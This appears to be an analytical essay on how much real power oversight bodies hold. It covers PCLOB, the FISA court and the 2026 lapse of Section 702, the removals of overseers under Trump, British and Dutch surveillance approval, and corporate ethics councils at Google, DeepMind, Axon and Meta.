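In 2023 the board's majority wanted the FISA court to approve searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications. The next April, a proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The board's report may have won the proposal some votes, but not enough to pass it. The split on the board is not enough to explain the failure, because the members had split by the same margin over the phone records. A more likely reason is that the board considered Section 702 valuable, so it could not tell Congress that a new restriction would have no downside. There was also no new leak on the scale of Snowden's.

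By 2026 the board had only one member, Beth Williams, who had dissented from the 2023 recommendation. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) praises the program and repeats FBI officials' worry that staff may now be searching too little. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". The report states that the full board approved the project in December 2024 but never voted on the result. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the full board had also adopted the rules under which staff could publish (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

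The staff report contains useful information, such as the rise in FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. But some of its reassurance is based on old evidence. It cites a Justice Department document from March 2025 for its finding that the FBI had made no improper searches solely for evidence of a crime since the 2024 law. In 2025, the FBI ran 1,081 searches solely for evidence of a crime using Americans' identifiers, compared with 114 such searches of all kinds in 2024, although the later figure may include duplicates.

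Supporters of the program quickly used the report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed it as a strong case for renewal, "just in time" for the vote. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that intelligence agencies were circulating it as current oversight. Publishing a report gives readers something to act on, but it can help the institution as easily as constrain it.

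### The ruling of March 17, 2026

The staff report covers only the surveillance rules that the FISA court approved in 2025. The court issued its secret ruling on the agencies' filter tools about two weeks before the report appeared. The staff judged that the filter the FBI disabled in early 2025 had probably posed little risk to privacy. According to press accounts summarized in the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the court found that the FBI had been using another, similar filter, and that the NSA and CIA also had such filters. Outsiders cannot check these accounts without the court's opinion.

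Senator Ron Wyden tried to get the classified surveillance opinion released before Congress voted on renewing Section 702. In April 2026 he agreed to a 45-day extension of the law in return for help from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee. In *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, his office called this a commitment to declassify the opinion, but Cotton and Warner only asked the administration to release it by May 15, and the administration refused. On June 3 Wyden (2026) could only urge senators and their cleared staff to read a classified letter he had left in a secure office.

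The law gives the government 180 days to release significant FISA court opinions. The deadline for this opinion passed on September 13, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The opinion was still secret on November 24, when EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release. The same ruling reapproved the program for another year and has been the only legal basis for the surveillance since Section 702 lapsed. The public therefore cannot read the court's criticism of the program or the decision that authorizes it.

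### Warnings without an explanation

Wyden was in the same position in May 2011, when he told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He meant the phone records program but could not say so. Julian Sanchez, who had coined the phrase "oversight theater" the year before, concluded that Wyden was probably talking about location tracking. The PCLOB later pointed out that location was the one kind of call data the program did not collect. Sanchez was a specialist looking for the answer and still guessed wrong, so most voters were unlikely to work out what Wyden meant.

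At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Snowden's documents showed otherwise three months later.

Wyden now says that several administrations have relied on a different secret interpretation, this one of Section 702, and that it directly affects Americans' privacy. He said in a speech that people would be "stunned that it took so long" to declassify it (Schneier, *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, 2026). *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that this interpretation is separate from the March 17 ruling, although some news reports confused the two. Elizabeth Goitein told the magazine that Wyden "does not cry wolf". His record is a good reason to believe that the interpretation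 exists and matters, but people who haven't seen it can't argue for or against it.

The Constitution would probably protect Wyden from prosecution if he read the secret aloud on the Senate floor. But the Senate could punish him, and he could lose his committee seat, and with it his access to future secrets.

### The case for secrecy

Rachel Brand dissented from the board's January 2014 findings on the phone records. She rejected the idea that a program or its legal justification "must necessarily be known to the public" to be lawful. She also worried that the country swings between demanding aggressive intelligence after an attack and punishing the agencies after a leak.

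There are practical reasons for secrecy too. Suppose a phone company reports each year how many customers are affected by surveillance orders, and the number jumps from a few thousand to many millions. Readers would know the company had received an order for bulk collection, and a terrorist could switch to another provider.

The board's majority answered that the government could publish the "purposes and framework" of a program while hiding its targets and the companies involved. The board took the phrase from testimony by Jane Harman, who had attended the secret briefings on warrantless wiretapping. Officials could have told the public that they wanted to use Section 215 to collect data in bulk, without revealing that the data was phone records. This rule is sensible for a program that affects millions of people for years. It works less well when a court is considering a single new technique,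 because explaining the legal question may reveal the technique. The board accepted that such rulings could stay secret.

Telling Congress about a program in secret can still prevent public debate, though defenders of secrecy can also say that Congress represents the public and can read what the public can't. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, the Justice Department gave it a classified description of bulk collection. The few senators who objected had to be so vague that no public debate followed. The government later argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing the law. The board rejected that argument, partly because voters could not have held anyone responsible for the decision.

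### Four rights over publication

The most basic right is to publish at all. The board has it for unclassified findings, but the public gets only a summary of its staff's classified report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. FISA court judges write their opinions, but the executive branch decides what to declassify. The Senate has more power to publish than it usually uses. Its rules let it vote to release classified information over the president's objection, but Cotton and Warner sent a request instead.

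An overseer that can publish its findings may still not control when they are released. The government released two critical FISA court opinions from early 2025 after 180 and 178 days, meeting the legal deadline but using almost all the time allowed. A delay that long can easily outlast a debate in Congress. An evaluator should compare the date of a finding with the date of its release, and check which decisions people made in between.

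The overseer should also be able to say what officials removed. For decades FISA court judges wrote nearly all their opinions without expecting outsiders to read them. They mixed secret facts with legal reasoning, so removing the facts could make the reasoning impossible to follow. The board suggested that judges separate the two and add an unclassified summary of what had to be blacked out. It also helps if someone can make officials justify what they remove. In 2013 the government said it could not produce a redacted version of a ruling on Section 215. Judge Saylor ordered it to explain why in detail, and a month later it had prepared a redacted version.

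Finally, an overseer must be able to report when officials refuse it access. The board said in January 2014 that the agencies had cooperated fully, which is reassuring only if it was free to say that they hadn't. It did use that report to ask for copies of the FISA court decisions that Congress already received. Observers from Congress have less freedom. Since 2024 some members and their staff have had a right to attend FISA court proceedings, but the Justice Department's procedures stop them from taking notes, exclude them from parts of the proceedings, and limit what they may tell colleagues. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to these restrictions in November 2025.

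## Check what happens when the overseer says no

An overseer that has found a problem still needs the institution to act on it. The overseer may only be able to advise against an activity, or it may be able to delay it, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. The effect of any of these decisions depends on what the institution can do next.

| Overseer's answer | Effect on the activity | What the institution can do next |
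|---|---|---|
| Advice against it | It continues | Follow the advice, or carry on and defend the decision if anyone asks |
| Delay | It waits | Supply what is missing, use an emergency exception or drop the plan |
| Conditional approval | It continues with changes | Make the changes or appeal |
| Prohibition | It loses that legal basis | Comply, appeal, rewrite the request, use another legal authority or ask for a new law |

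On March 17, 2026, the FISA court conditionally renewed the Section 702 program for a year but objected to the agencies' filter tools. The government had until April 16 to fix the problem or appeal, and it decided to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). Collection could continue in the meantime, so the judge could object to the tools without shutting down the program.

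A refusal may not stop an activity if officials have another way to authorize it. In 1981 the Justice Department asked the FISA court to approve a search of premises controlled by a foreign power, but it wanted the court to refuse and attached a memorandum arguing that the court had no power to approve the search. The court agreed and refused. Officials then authorized such searches on the president's authority until Congress brought them under FISA in 1994.

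### The lapse of Section 702

A surveillance program can continue after Congress lets the law behind it expire. On June 11, 2026, the House voted 198–218 against extending Section 702 until July 2. The law lapsed at the end of June 12, but the agencies continued their surveillance.

A transition rule allowed this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Under the 2008 act that created Section 702, any "order, authorization, or directive" in force when the law lapses stays in force until its own expiration date. In March, the court had approved the program's rules for a year, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

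The directives are the government's instructions to communications companies. A company can still challenge one before the FISA court, but the court can still enforce it and hold the company in contempt. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports a penalty of $250,000 a day for refusing. The companies also keep their legal protection against customer lawsuits. In 2008 the court ruled that it could enforce a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired, so a company would probably lose a challenge based on the lapse alone.

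Congress's refusal therefore worked as about nine months' notice. A transition period is reasonable, since an abrupt stop could cut off an investigation halfway through. But the rule also lets the executive branch delay the effect of an expiration by getting a new yearly approval shortly beforehand. In 2026 the court gave its approval about a month before the law's original April deadline.

The lapse will matter much more if Congress has still not acted when the approval runs out. For surveillance that Section 702 used to cover, the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court decided 257 proposals for individual surveillance and searches that year.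 Even if officials could show probable cause for every target, neither they nor the judges could process anywhere near that many applications.

#### A substitute executive order

Some senators were already looking for another legal authority before the law lapsed. On June 6, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Congressional Research Service, they wanted the intelligence agencies to identify the targets they might lose, find other ways of collecting on them and, "if necessary", draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

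The senators asked only for a draft order, and its legality would depend on what it covered. Presidents have long authorized intelligence collection abroad by executive order. An order for collection inside the United States without the FISA court would revive the dispute over President Bush's warrantless wiretapping, because Congress wrote FISA to be the exclusive means for such surveillance. Unless companies cooperated voluntarily, the order would also be less useful than Section 702, which required them to hand over messages.

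Oddly, the request came from the chairs of two committees that are supposed to check the agencies. They were asking the executive branch to prepare to work around a decision by Congress.

#### Why the House refused

Lawmakers had argued for months about whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. By early June they seemed to be moving toward a three-year extension with moderate reforms but no warrant. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no national security experience and was known for using his post to attack people Trump considered enemies.

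Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said there was "nothing really to talk about" until Trump dropped Pulte, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline*. Hagen (2026) reported in *Himes, CT delegation oppose FISA over Trump's intelligence pick* that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a reliable supporter of the program, also opposed the extension. Himes and other Democratic leaders said in a joint statement that they wanted significant privacy reforms too. A group of conservative Republicans voted no because the bill contained no such reforms.

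Pulte's appointment was probably decisive for Democrats like Himes, because they went back to supporting renewal after his brief time in the job. Their objection was still relevant to surveillance. Officials inside the executive branch approve the FBI's searches for Americans, so it matters who leads the branch's intelligence work. The Democratic leaders said Pulte had shown he was willing to search government databases for damaging material on Trump's opponents.

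On the afternoon of the House vote, Trump named the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton as the permanent nominee and said Pulte would serve only "for a short while". The Democrats' refusal may have hastened that choice. If so, it constrained the president over an appointment but had not yet limited the surveillance.

#### Renewal in December 2026

Congress had still not renewed the law in early December. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes, before the new Congress takes over in January. As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include it. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director have asked Congress to restore the program. EFF and more than 25 other groups oppose using the defense bill and want a warrant requirement.

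Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which gives supporters of the existing program a reason to hurry. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes as saying that if Congress waits until early 2027, "it's going to be a very different 702". Himes and Mark Warner, his counterpart on the Senate committee, want to act before then, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Ron Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms and told Sledge he had never felt so close to achieving them. The lapse has therefore strengthened the reformers' bargaining position, though it has not stopped any collection.

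### The technique the FISA court refused

The FISA court rejected the FBI's classified technique in January 2025 because the government lacked probable cause for each facility it wanted to monitor. The government released the court's legal reasoning that July.

The law requires probable cause about both the target and "each of the facilities or places" under surveillance, as ODNI explained when it released the opinion. A facility can be, for example, a telephone line or an email account.

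To see why the word "each" matters, suppose agents know that a foreign spy uses one of 20 phones in an office, but not which one. They may have strong evidence about the spy, but any particular phone has only a 5% chance of being the right one. Monitoring all 20 would expose the other users' calls, which the requirement is meant to prevent.

The requirement allows some new techniques. In 2020, the court ruled on the same requirement and granted the warrant under a new interpretation of "facilities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. So the government could reasonably hope to win with a different technique or better evidence.

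The government had several other options after the 2025 refusal. It could appeal to the review court, or submit a narrower request with evidence about each facility. If the target was a foreigner abroad, Section 702 was still in force and did not require a judge to approve individual targets or facilities. The attorney general can also authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order. This surveillance can cover only channels used exclusively by foreign powers, or certain signals other than speech from property they control, and there must be no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' communications.

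ODNI did not mention an appeal or explain what the FBI did next. The refusal blocked the technique as proposed, but the FBI may have got the same information another way. The congressional intelligence committees are well placed to find out, because the Justice Department had to give Congress the classified opinion within 45 days.

### Prior approval in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain and the Netherlands both put a second decision-maker between a minister and the start of surveillance. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister signs a warrant and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. In an urgent case the surveillance can start first, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the agency has to stop as soon as it can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what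 it collected.

After a refusal, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider, and the agency can rewrite the request. The commissioners apply the principles that British courts use to review government decisions, so they check whether the minister acted lawfully and reasonably, including whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, rather than simply substituting their own view of whether the operation is a good idea.

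The Dutch board, known as the TIB, began work in 2018. It has three members, most of them experienced judges. The board reviews a minister's permission before the intelligence services can use powers such as hacking or interception. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the permission lapses. At first the government had no right of appeal.

Both systems approve the great majority of requests. As the FISA court's figures show, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how strict an overseer is. The Dutch government's reaction to refusals is better evidence. The board refused requests to intercept internet cables in bulk because it did not consider them targeted enough. The intelligence services complained that the law, as the board applied it, made them too slow against foreign hackers.

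The government responded with a temporary law that took effect in July 2024. For investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs, the law moved some checks from before an operation to during it, under a separate oversight committee that can order the services to stop. It also let the government appeal rulings by the board or the committee to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the board's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan.

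The new law suggests that the board's refusals were a real obstacle, since a government has little reason to change the law to get around an overseer that approves whatever it wants. It also shows that a binding refusal lasts only as long as the legislature supports it. The Dutch government at least made the change openly, and the committee's power to stop an operation partly replaces the checks the law removed. A committee that steps in later can judge what the services are actually doing, but by then the services may already have read people's messages.

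### Influence without authority

Some overseers have an effect even though they can't refuse anything. Schlanger (2014), in *Offices of Goodness*, studied offices that promote a value secondary to their agency's main mission, or even one that hinders it. She had run one, the civil rights and civil liberties office at the Department of Homeland Security, from 2010 to 2012.

These offices can usually advise, join discussions and report to outsiders. Some can delay a decision by withholding their clearance, but they generally cannot overrule the officials who run operations. Their influence comes partly from attending meetings. In a review of the study for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, Adrian Vermeule argues that agencies often neglect civil liberties because nobody thinks of them. One person who raises the subject at the right meeting can change the decision. Officials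 may also adjust a plan beforehand to keep the office from complaining to Congress or the press.

Schlanger saw up close how such offices work, which may have given her some reason to think well of them. But she warns that agency leaders can co-opt them, and that politicians may want credit for creating an office without giving it real power. She concludes that an office's influence and commitment need deliberate upkeep. Vermeule accepts that such offices may be helpless against deliberate abuse.

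An evaluator can test for this influence by comparing early drafts of a policy with the final version to see which of the office's objections led to changes. The evaluator can also find out when officials first consulted the office, because advice is much easier to ignore once they have bought the software and promised results to the minister.

### Does the power to stop make overseers timid?

An overseer whose only power is drastic may be afraid to use it. Before the House vote, Speaker Mike Johnson warned that losing Section 702 would be "very dangerous" with the World Cup and other large events under way. Glenn Gerstell, the former NSA lawyer, thought the risk was small but called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. If an attack follows a refusal, the overseer can expect much of the blame, whereas the damage from approving a bad program is often secret and spread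 over many people. Drastic action can also fail, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and reinstated him within days.

The power to approve can also make an overseer complicit. A judge who has approved a program for years may be reluctant to conclude that it was unlawful all along. In Britain, the judicial commissioners who approve warrants belong to the organization that later inspects how agencies use them, so that organization may have to criticize surveillance its own members approved. The Dutch system reduces this conflict by giving approval and inspection to separate bodies.

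The FISA court has not always given in to these pressures. It refused to approve Section 702 rules in 2011, 2018 and early 2025, and each time the government eventually changed them. These refusals were easier to issue than a permanent ban because the government could fix the problem and reapply, but they still had force because officials needed the approval. An overseer with several intermediate powers, such as refusing approval until a problem is fixed, is therefore less likely to have to either approve everything or cause a crisis.

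Institutions are likely to ignore advice when they have understood the objection and want to go ahead anyway. In 2023 the privacy board called for court approval of searches for information about Americans, but it did not persuade the executive branch or Congress. Its advice on phone records had more effect because it supported a change that Congress was already considering and had the power to impose. The offices Schlanger describes are most useful before officials have made up their minds. When secret work has serious consequences, advice is a poor substitute for the power to stop it, but advice can alert whoever holds that power.

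### When did the overseer last use the power?

The most direct way to test an overseer's power to stop an activity is to find the last time the overseer used it, then check whether the activity stopped and what was lost as a result. If there is no recent example, the test is inconclusive, for the same reason that a year without refusals is.

An assessment of a refusal's effects should include what happened to the overseer as well as to the institution. The Dutch board's refusals delayed the intelligence services and reduced their access to data, and then led to the board losing part of its role. If every serious refusal reduces the overseer's powers, its members will probably become more cautious about refusing.

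The hardest part to establish is often whether the activity stopped, because officials may continue it under another name or legal basis. The Justice Department shut down the FBI's first uncounted filter in early 2025, but the FBI reportedly kept using a similar one, seemingly with the department's approval, according to the Brennan Center.

Section 215 is an even better warning, because the FBI was still using it to collect data on a large scale more than five years after Congress let it expire in March 2020. An exception allows the FBI to keep using it for investigations that began before it expired and for offenses that took place before then. The American Prospect reports that the number of unique identifiers in the information collected under it rose by 324% in 2025, to more than 268,000. One order can produce many identifiers, so the increase does not necessarily mean more investigations.

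Congress used its power over Section 702 in June 2026, and so far the collection has continued. If Congress has not renewed the law by March 17, 2027, an evaluator should check whether the agencies stop collecting, seek individual court orders, or continue under an executive order.

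## Check who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseer

The Dutch surveillance board lost part of its role after refusing requests the government wanted approved. A government that also controls its overseers' jobs can act faster by removing people who might refuse. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three of the four members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and about 17 inspectors general.

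### The privacy board loses its quorum

On January 21, the day after Trump took office, a White House personnel official emailed board members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten and gave them two days to resign. They refused, and the White House fired them along with the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. EPIC (2025) noted that nobody had given a reason for the firings. All three were Democratic members, although Trump had nominated LeBlanc and Felten in 2018.

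The board needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The remaining member, Beth Williams, could not adopt findings or recommendations on the board's behalf, so the board could no longer tell Congress in its own name that a program was unlawful, as it had in 2014. The Record reported that a spokesman said the staff and Williams had "significant ability to continue functioning". They kept some ability because the full board's rules let the staff publish reports without a quorum.

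LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. They argued that the firings were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. The case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA's use of the phone records in 2009.

The board's statute has no rule about removal, which made the two members' case harder. Under the original 2004 law, members served at the pleasure of the president, but Congress dropped those words when it made the board independent in 2007. Judge Walton concluded that Congress had implied some protection. On May 21 he ruled the removals unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

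His order lasted six weeks, until the federal appeals court in Washington suspended it on July 1 while the government appealed. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that officials who answer only to the president normally serve at the president's pleasure, and that Congress must use very clear language to change that. Courts have occasionally inferred a protection that Congress did not write down, but only for bodies that decide cases. The privacy board analyzes and advises, so the court found no such protection for its members. The judges also rejected the argument that the removals would leave the board without a quorum, because the Supreme Court had kept removed officials off two other boards despite similar arguments.

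### Trump v. Slaughter

In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. Courts initially read it as protecting members of many such boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

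On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever was left of the 1935 case. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters, and that officials who use this power must answer to the president. In his view, an official the president can't remove isn't accountable in this way.

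This is a serious argument about an agency that writes rules and sues companies, since voters who dislike its decisions should have some way to change them. It is less convincing for an agency that checks the executive branch, because the person who can dismiss the overseers is in charge of the officials they review. Congress could still hold such an agency accountable by cutting its budget or abolishing it.

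The ruling may not apply to every overseer. The justices did not define the limits of executive power, and they acknowledged that an office without any of it might fall outside the rule. The D.C. Circuit (2025) had raised a similar possibility the previous December, when it upheld Trump's removal of members of two boards that handle labor and civil service disputes. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the old precedent might still apply only to "purely advisory" agencies, such as the Commission on Civil Rights.

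The privacy board's members got no implied protection from dismissal because their agency only advises. But Congress may still be able to protect members of such agencies if it does so explicitly. It could add a sentence to the board's statute and let the courts decide whether the protection is valid, though the president would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override a veto.

On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve director on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case before Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Where the law requires cause for dismissal, a right to answer the charge can be worth having, because whoever fires the overseer must give a reason that still holds up after the overseer has responded.

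In mid-November, with the privacy board's case still open, James (2026) urged the appeals court in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* to side with the removed members. But a victory would no longer restore the board's three-member quorum. Under Walton's order, LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028 and Felten could have served only until January 29, 2026, so the board would have only two members, LeBlanc and Williams. Because of the delay, the administration already has most of what it would have gained by winning.

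### What one member can do

The board has remained active. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists activities including a public forum on "debanking", a speech by Williams to NSA staff, and an op-ed in which she urged Congress to renew Section 702. Critics consider her too close to the administration. Nextgov noted that she served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, and Senator Ron Wyden objected that the only member left was "a former Trump appointee".

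The staff can still criticize an agency, so calling the board pure theater goes too far. Their 2026 report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats credited the bureau with a lot of effort but concluded that the process lacked rigor and clarity, and that its results did not meaningfully affect where resources went.

Disagreement among members has disappeared. When the full board split over the phone records and over searches for Americans, readers could compare the majority's reasons with the dissents. With Williams as the only member, nobody on the board can dissent from the staff reports it publishes.

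The removals also alarmed people who do business with Europe. European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protections. To satisfy it, the United States created a Data Protection Review Court in 2022 to handle Europeans' complaints about American surveillance, and assigned the privacy board to review the arrangement every year. Fortune (2025) warned that a paralyzed board would bring down "a central pillar" of the transatlantic data deal.

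That had not happened by July 2026, when Williams met the European commissioner responsible to discuss the board's continuing role. After *Slaughter*, some commentators argued that the review court's independence was also in doubt, but Propp and Swire disputed this. Foreign allies are among the outsiders Ashley Deeks hopes will check secret programs, and they have leverage here because American companies need the data. But if European officials accept yearly reviews from a one-member board, they will help maintain the kind of ceremony Meyer and Rowan described.

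A president can also disable a board without dismissing anyone, by leaving its seats empty. The privacy board had no members between 2008 and 2012. In January 2025 EPIC asked the White House to nominate a full bipartisan slate, but in late 2026 Williams was still the board's only member. At another agency, the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, Trump had removed every member by July 2026. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) discusses that commission.

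### Inspectors general

Inspectors general have better access than almost any other overseer, but most of those in large departments work for the president who appoints them. Congress lets the president dismiss them without cause, but requires the president to notify it 30 days beforehand and give reasons.

In April 2020, Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. The requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons did little to protect Atkinson. Trump's letter to Congress cited little more than a loss of confidence, and he put Atkinson on leave for the notice period. In 2022 Congress tightened the law, and the president must now give a "substantive rationale" with detailed reasons for each case.

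On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". It did not give Congress the notice or detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, he could send Congress the proper notice and remove them again a month later.

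The ruling follows from how Congress wrote the protection. Requiring notice and reasons makes a dismissal public and delays it by a month, which can help if legislators use that time to object, but it does not keep the inspector general in office. In this case Congress did not get the month's notice either, and the court provided no effective remedy.

Withholding money is a quieter way to weaken inspectors general than firing them. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and a website that publishes their reports went offline. The office released some of the money after Republican senators objected.

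Michael Horowitz, whose staff exposed the errors in the Carter Page applications, kept his post in January 2025 and moved to the Federal Reserve later that year. That is a reason for caution about inferring that Trump targeted effective watchdogs in particular. Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in one night and gave the same explanation for all of them, so he was probably reacting to the office more than to any single report. Atkinson's dismissal is much clearer evidence that an inspector general was punished for doing the job.

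### Judges and committee chairs

FISA court judges have the strongest protection of any overseer discussed so far. The chief justice picks them from sitting federal judges for a single term of up to seven years. Afterward they return to their ordinary courts, where they hold office for life. A president angry about a refusal can't dismiss them or cut their pay. The weakness is that one person chooses the whole court without needing anyone's consent.

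Members of the congressional committees answer to voters but owe their committee seats to party leaders. In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner told CBS News that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", meaning Trump's circle. Johnson denied that Trump was behind the decision. Either way, a chair who can lose the post without explanation has a reason to avoid annoying the Speaker, who may in turn want to avoid annoying the president.

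### Councils that a company can close

Public overseers are at least established by statute, which takes an act of Congress to repeal. A company's ethics council usually has only a charter or an announcement, and it lacks the kind of authority over the company that the governing bodies of OpenAI and Anthropic hold.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as face recognition. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. On April 4, before the council had ever met, Google told Vox that the council couldn't function as planned and that the company was ending it.

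The council's members could not have prevented this, since Google had chosen them, written their task and promised them no term. There is also no sign that Google feared their advice. Employees were the ones who constrained the company, by changing its decision to create the council.

DeepMind, the British AI company Google had bought in 2014, made a more serious attempt. Its health division was building Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of kidney failure. A London hospital trust had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients. Britain's data protection regulator found in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law by doing so. DeepMind had already appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers in 2016, chaired by former member of Parliament Julian Huppert. They could question staff, spend a small budget on outside experts and publish a report every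 year.

The reviewers published two reports. In the second, in June 2018, they pressed DeepMind Health to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel ended because the division it reviewed would no longer exist. The reviewers had good access and freedom to publish, but they had no say over the reorganization, which involved the relationship they had asked about. They also left little evidence that DeepMind changed any decisions because of them, although a regulator's investigation during the same period makes their influence hard to isolate.

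### Axon's board

Axon sells Tasers and a large share of the body cameras that American police wear. Its AI ethics board, formed in 2018, has the best record of any purely advisory council covered here. In June 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed the same day. The board's reasons were that the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

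It is debatable how much Axon gave up by accepting the advice. It had no finished product to withdraw, and the decision brought good publicity. But police departments were a natural market for face recognition, and a smaller competitor, Wolfcom, was soon developing it for its own cameras. Axon gave up at least the chance to be first, so the decision probably counts as constraint.

Axon wanted to build a drone that carried a Taser, and for about a year the board discussed a limited trial with police. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against the trial. On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much more ambitious plan than the one the board had rejected. Within days nine of the twelve members resigned and Axon paused the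 project.

Smith announced the drone despite the vote. The resignations and the public criticism around them seem to have kept him from going further, at least for a while. The board thus had its last and most visible effect when the resignations ended it in its old form.

Axon then set up the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council and kept adding AI to its products. In 2024 it began selling Draft One, which drafts police reports from body camera audio. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, started testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, the Associated Press reported. Smith presented the test as early research on accuracy and safeguards. Barry Friedman, who had led the old board, worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting.

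The restriction had by then lasted more than six years, about half of them after the resignations, though it was a promise with no legal force. Advice can therefore still have an effect after the people who gave it have left, but a company can easily revisit such a promise once nobody remains who could resign over it. Face recognition has improved since 2019, and a new review might reasonably reach a different answer, but the board that set the original conditions was not there to judge whether Axon had met them.

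### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built the most elaborate council of this kind. Its Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021, reviews the company's choices about what users may post. Meta must carry out a ruling on an individual post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the board's policy recommendations, normally within 60 days, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

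Meta also gave the board more tenure protection than other companies' councils have. It put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board and added $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

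Meta keeps influence in less direct ways. It chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other early members, and it appoints the trustees. It also decides whether to add money when the trust runs low. The board cut staff in 2024, and members who want it to survive know that Meta would have to fund it.

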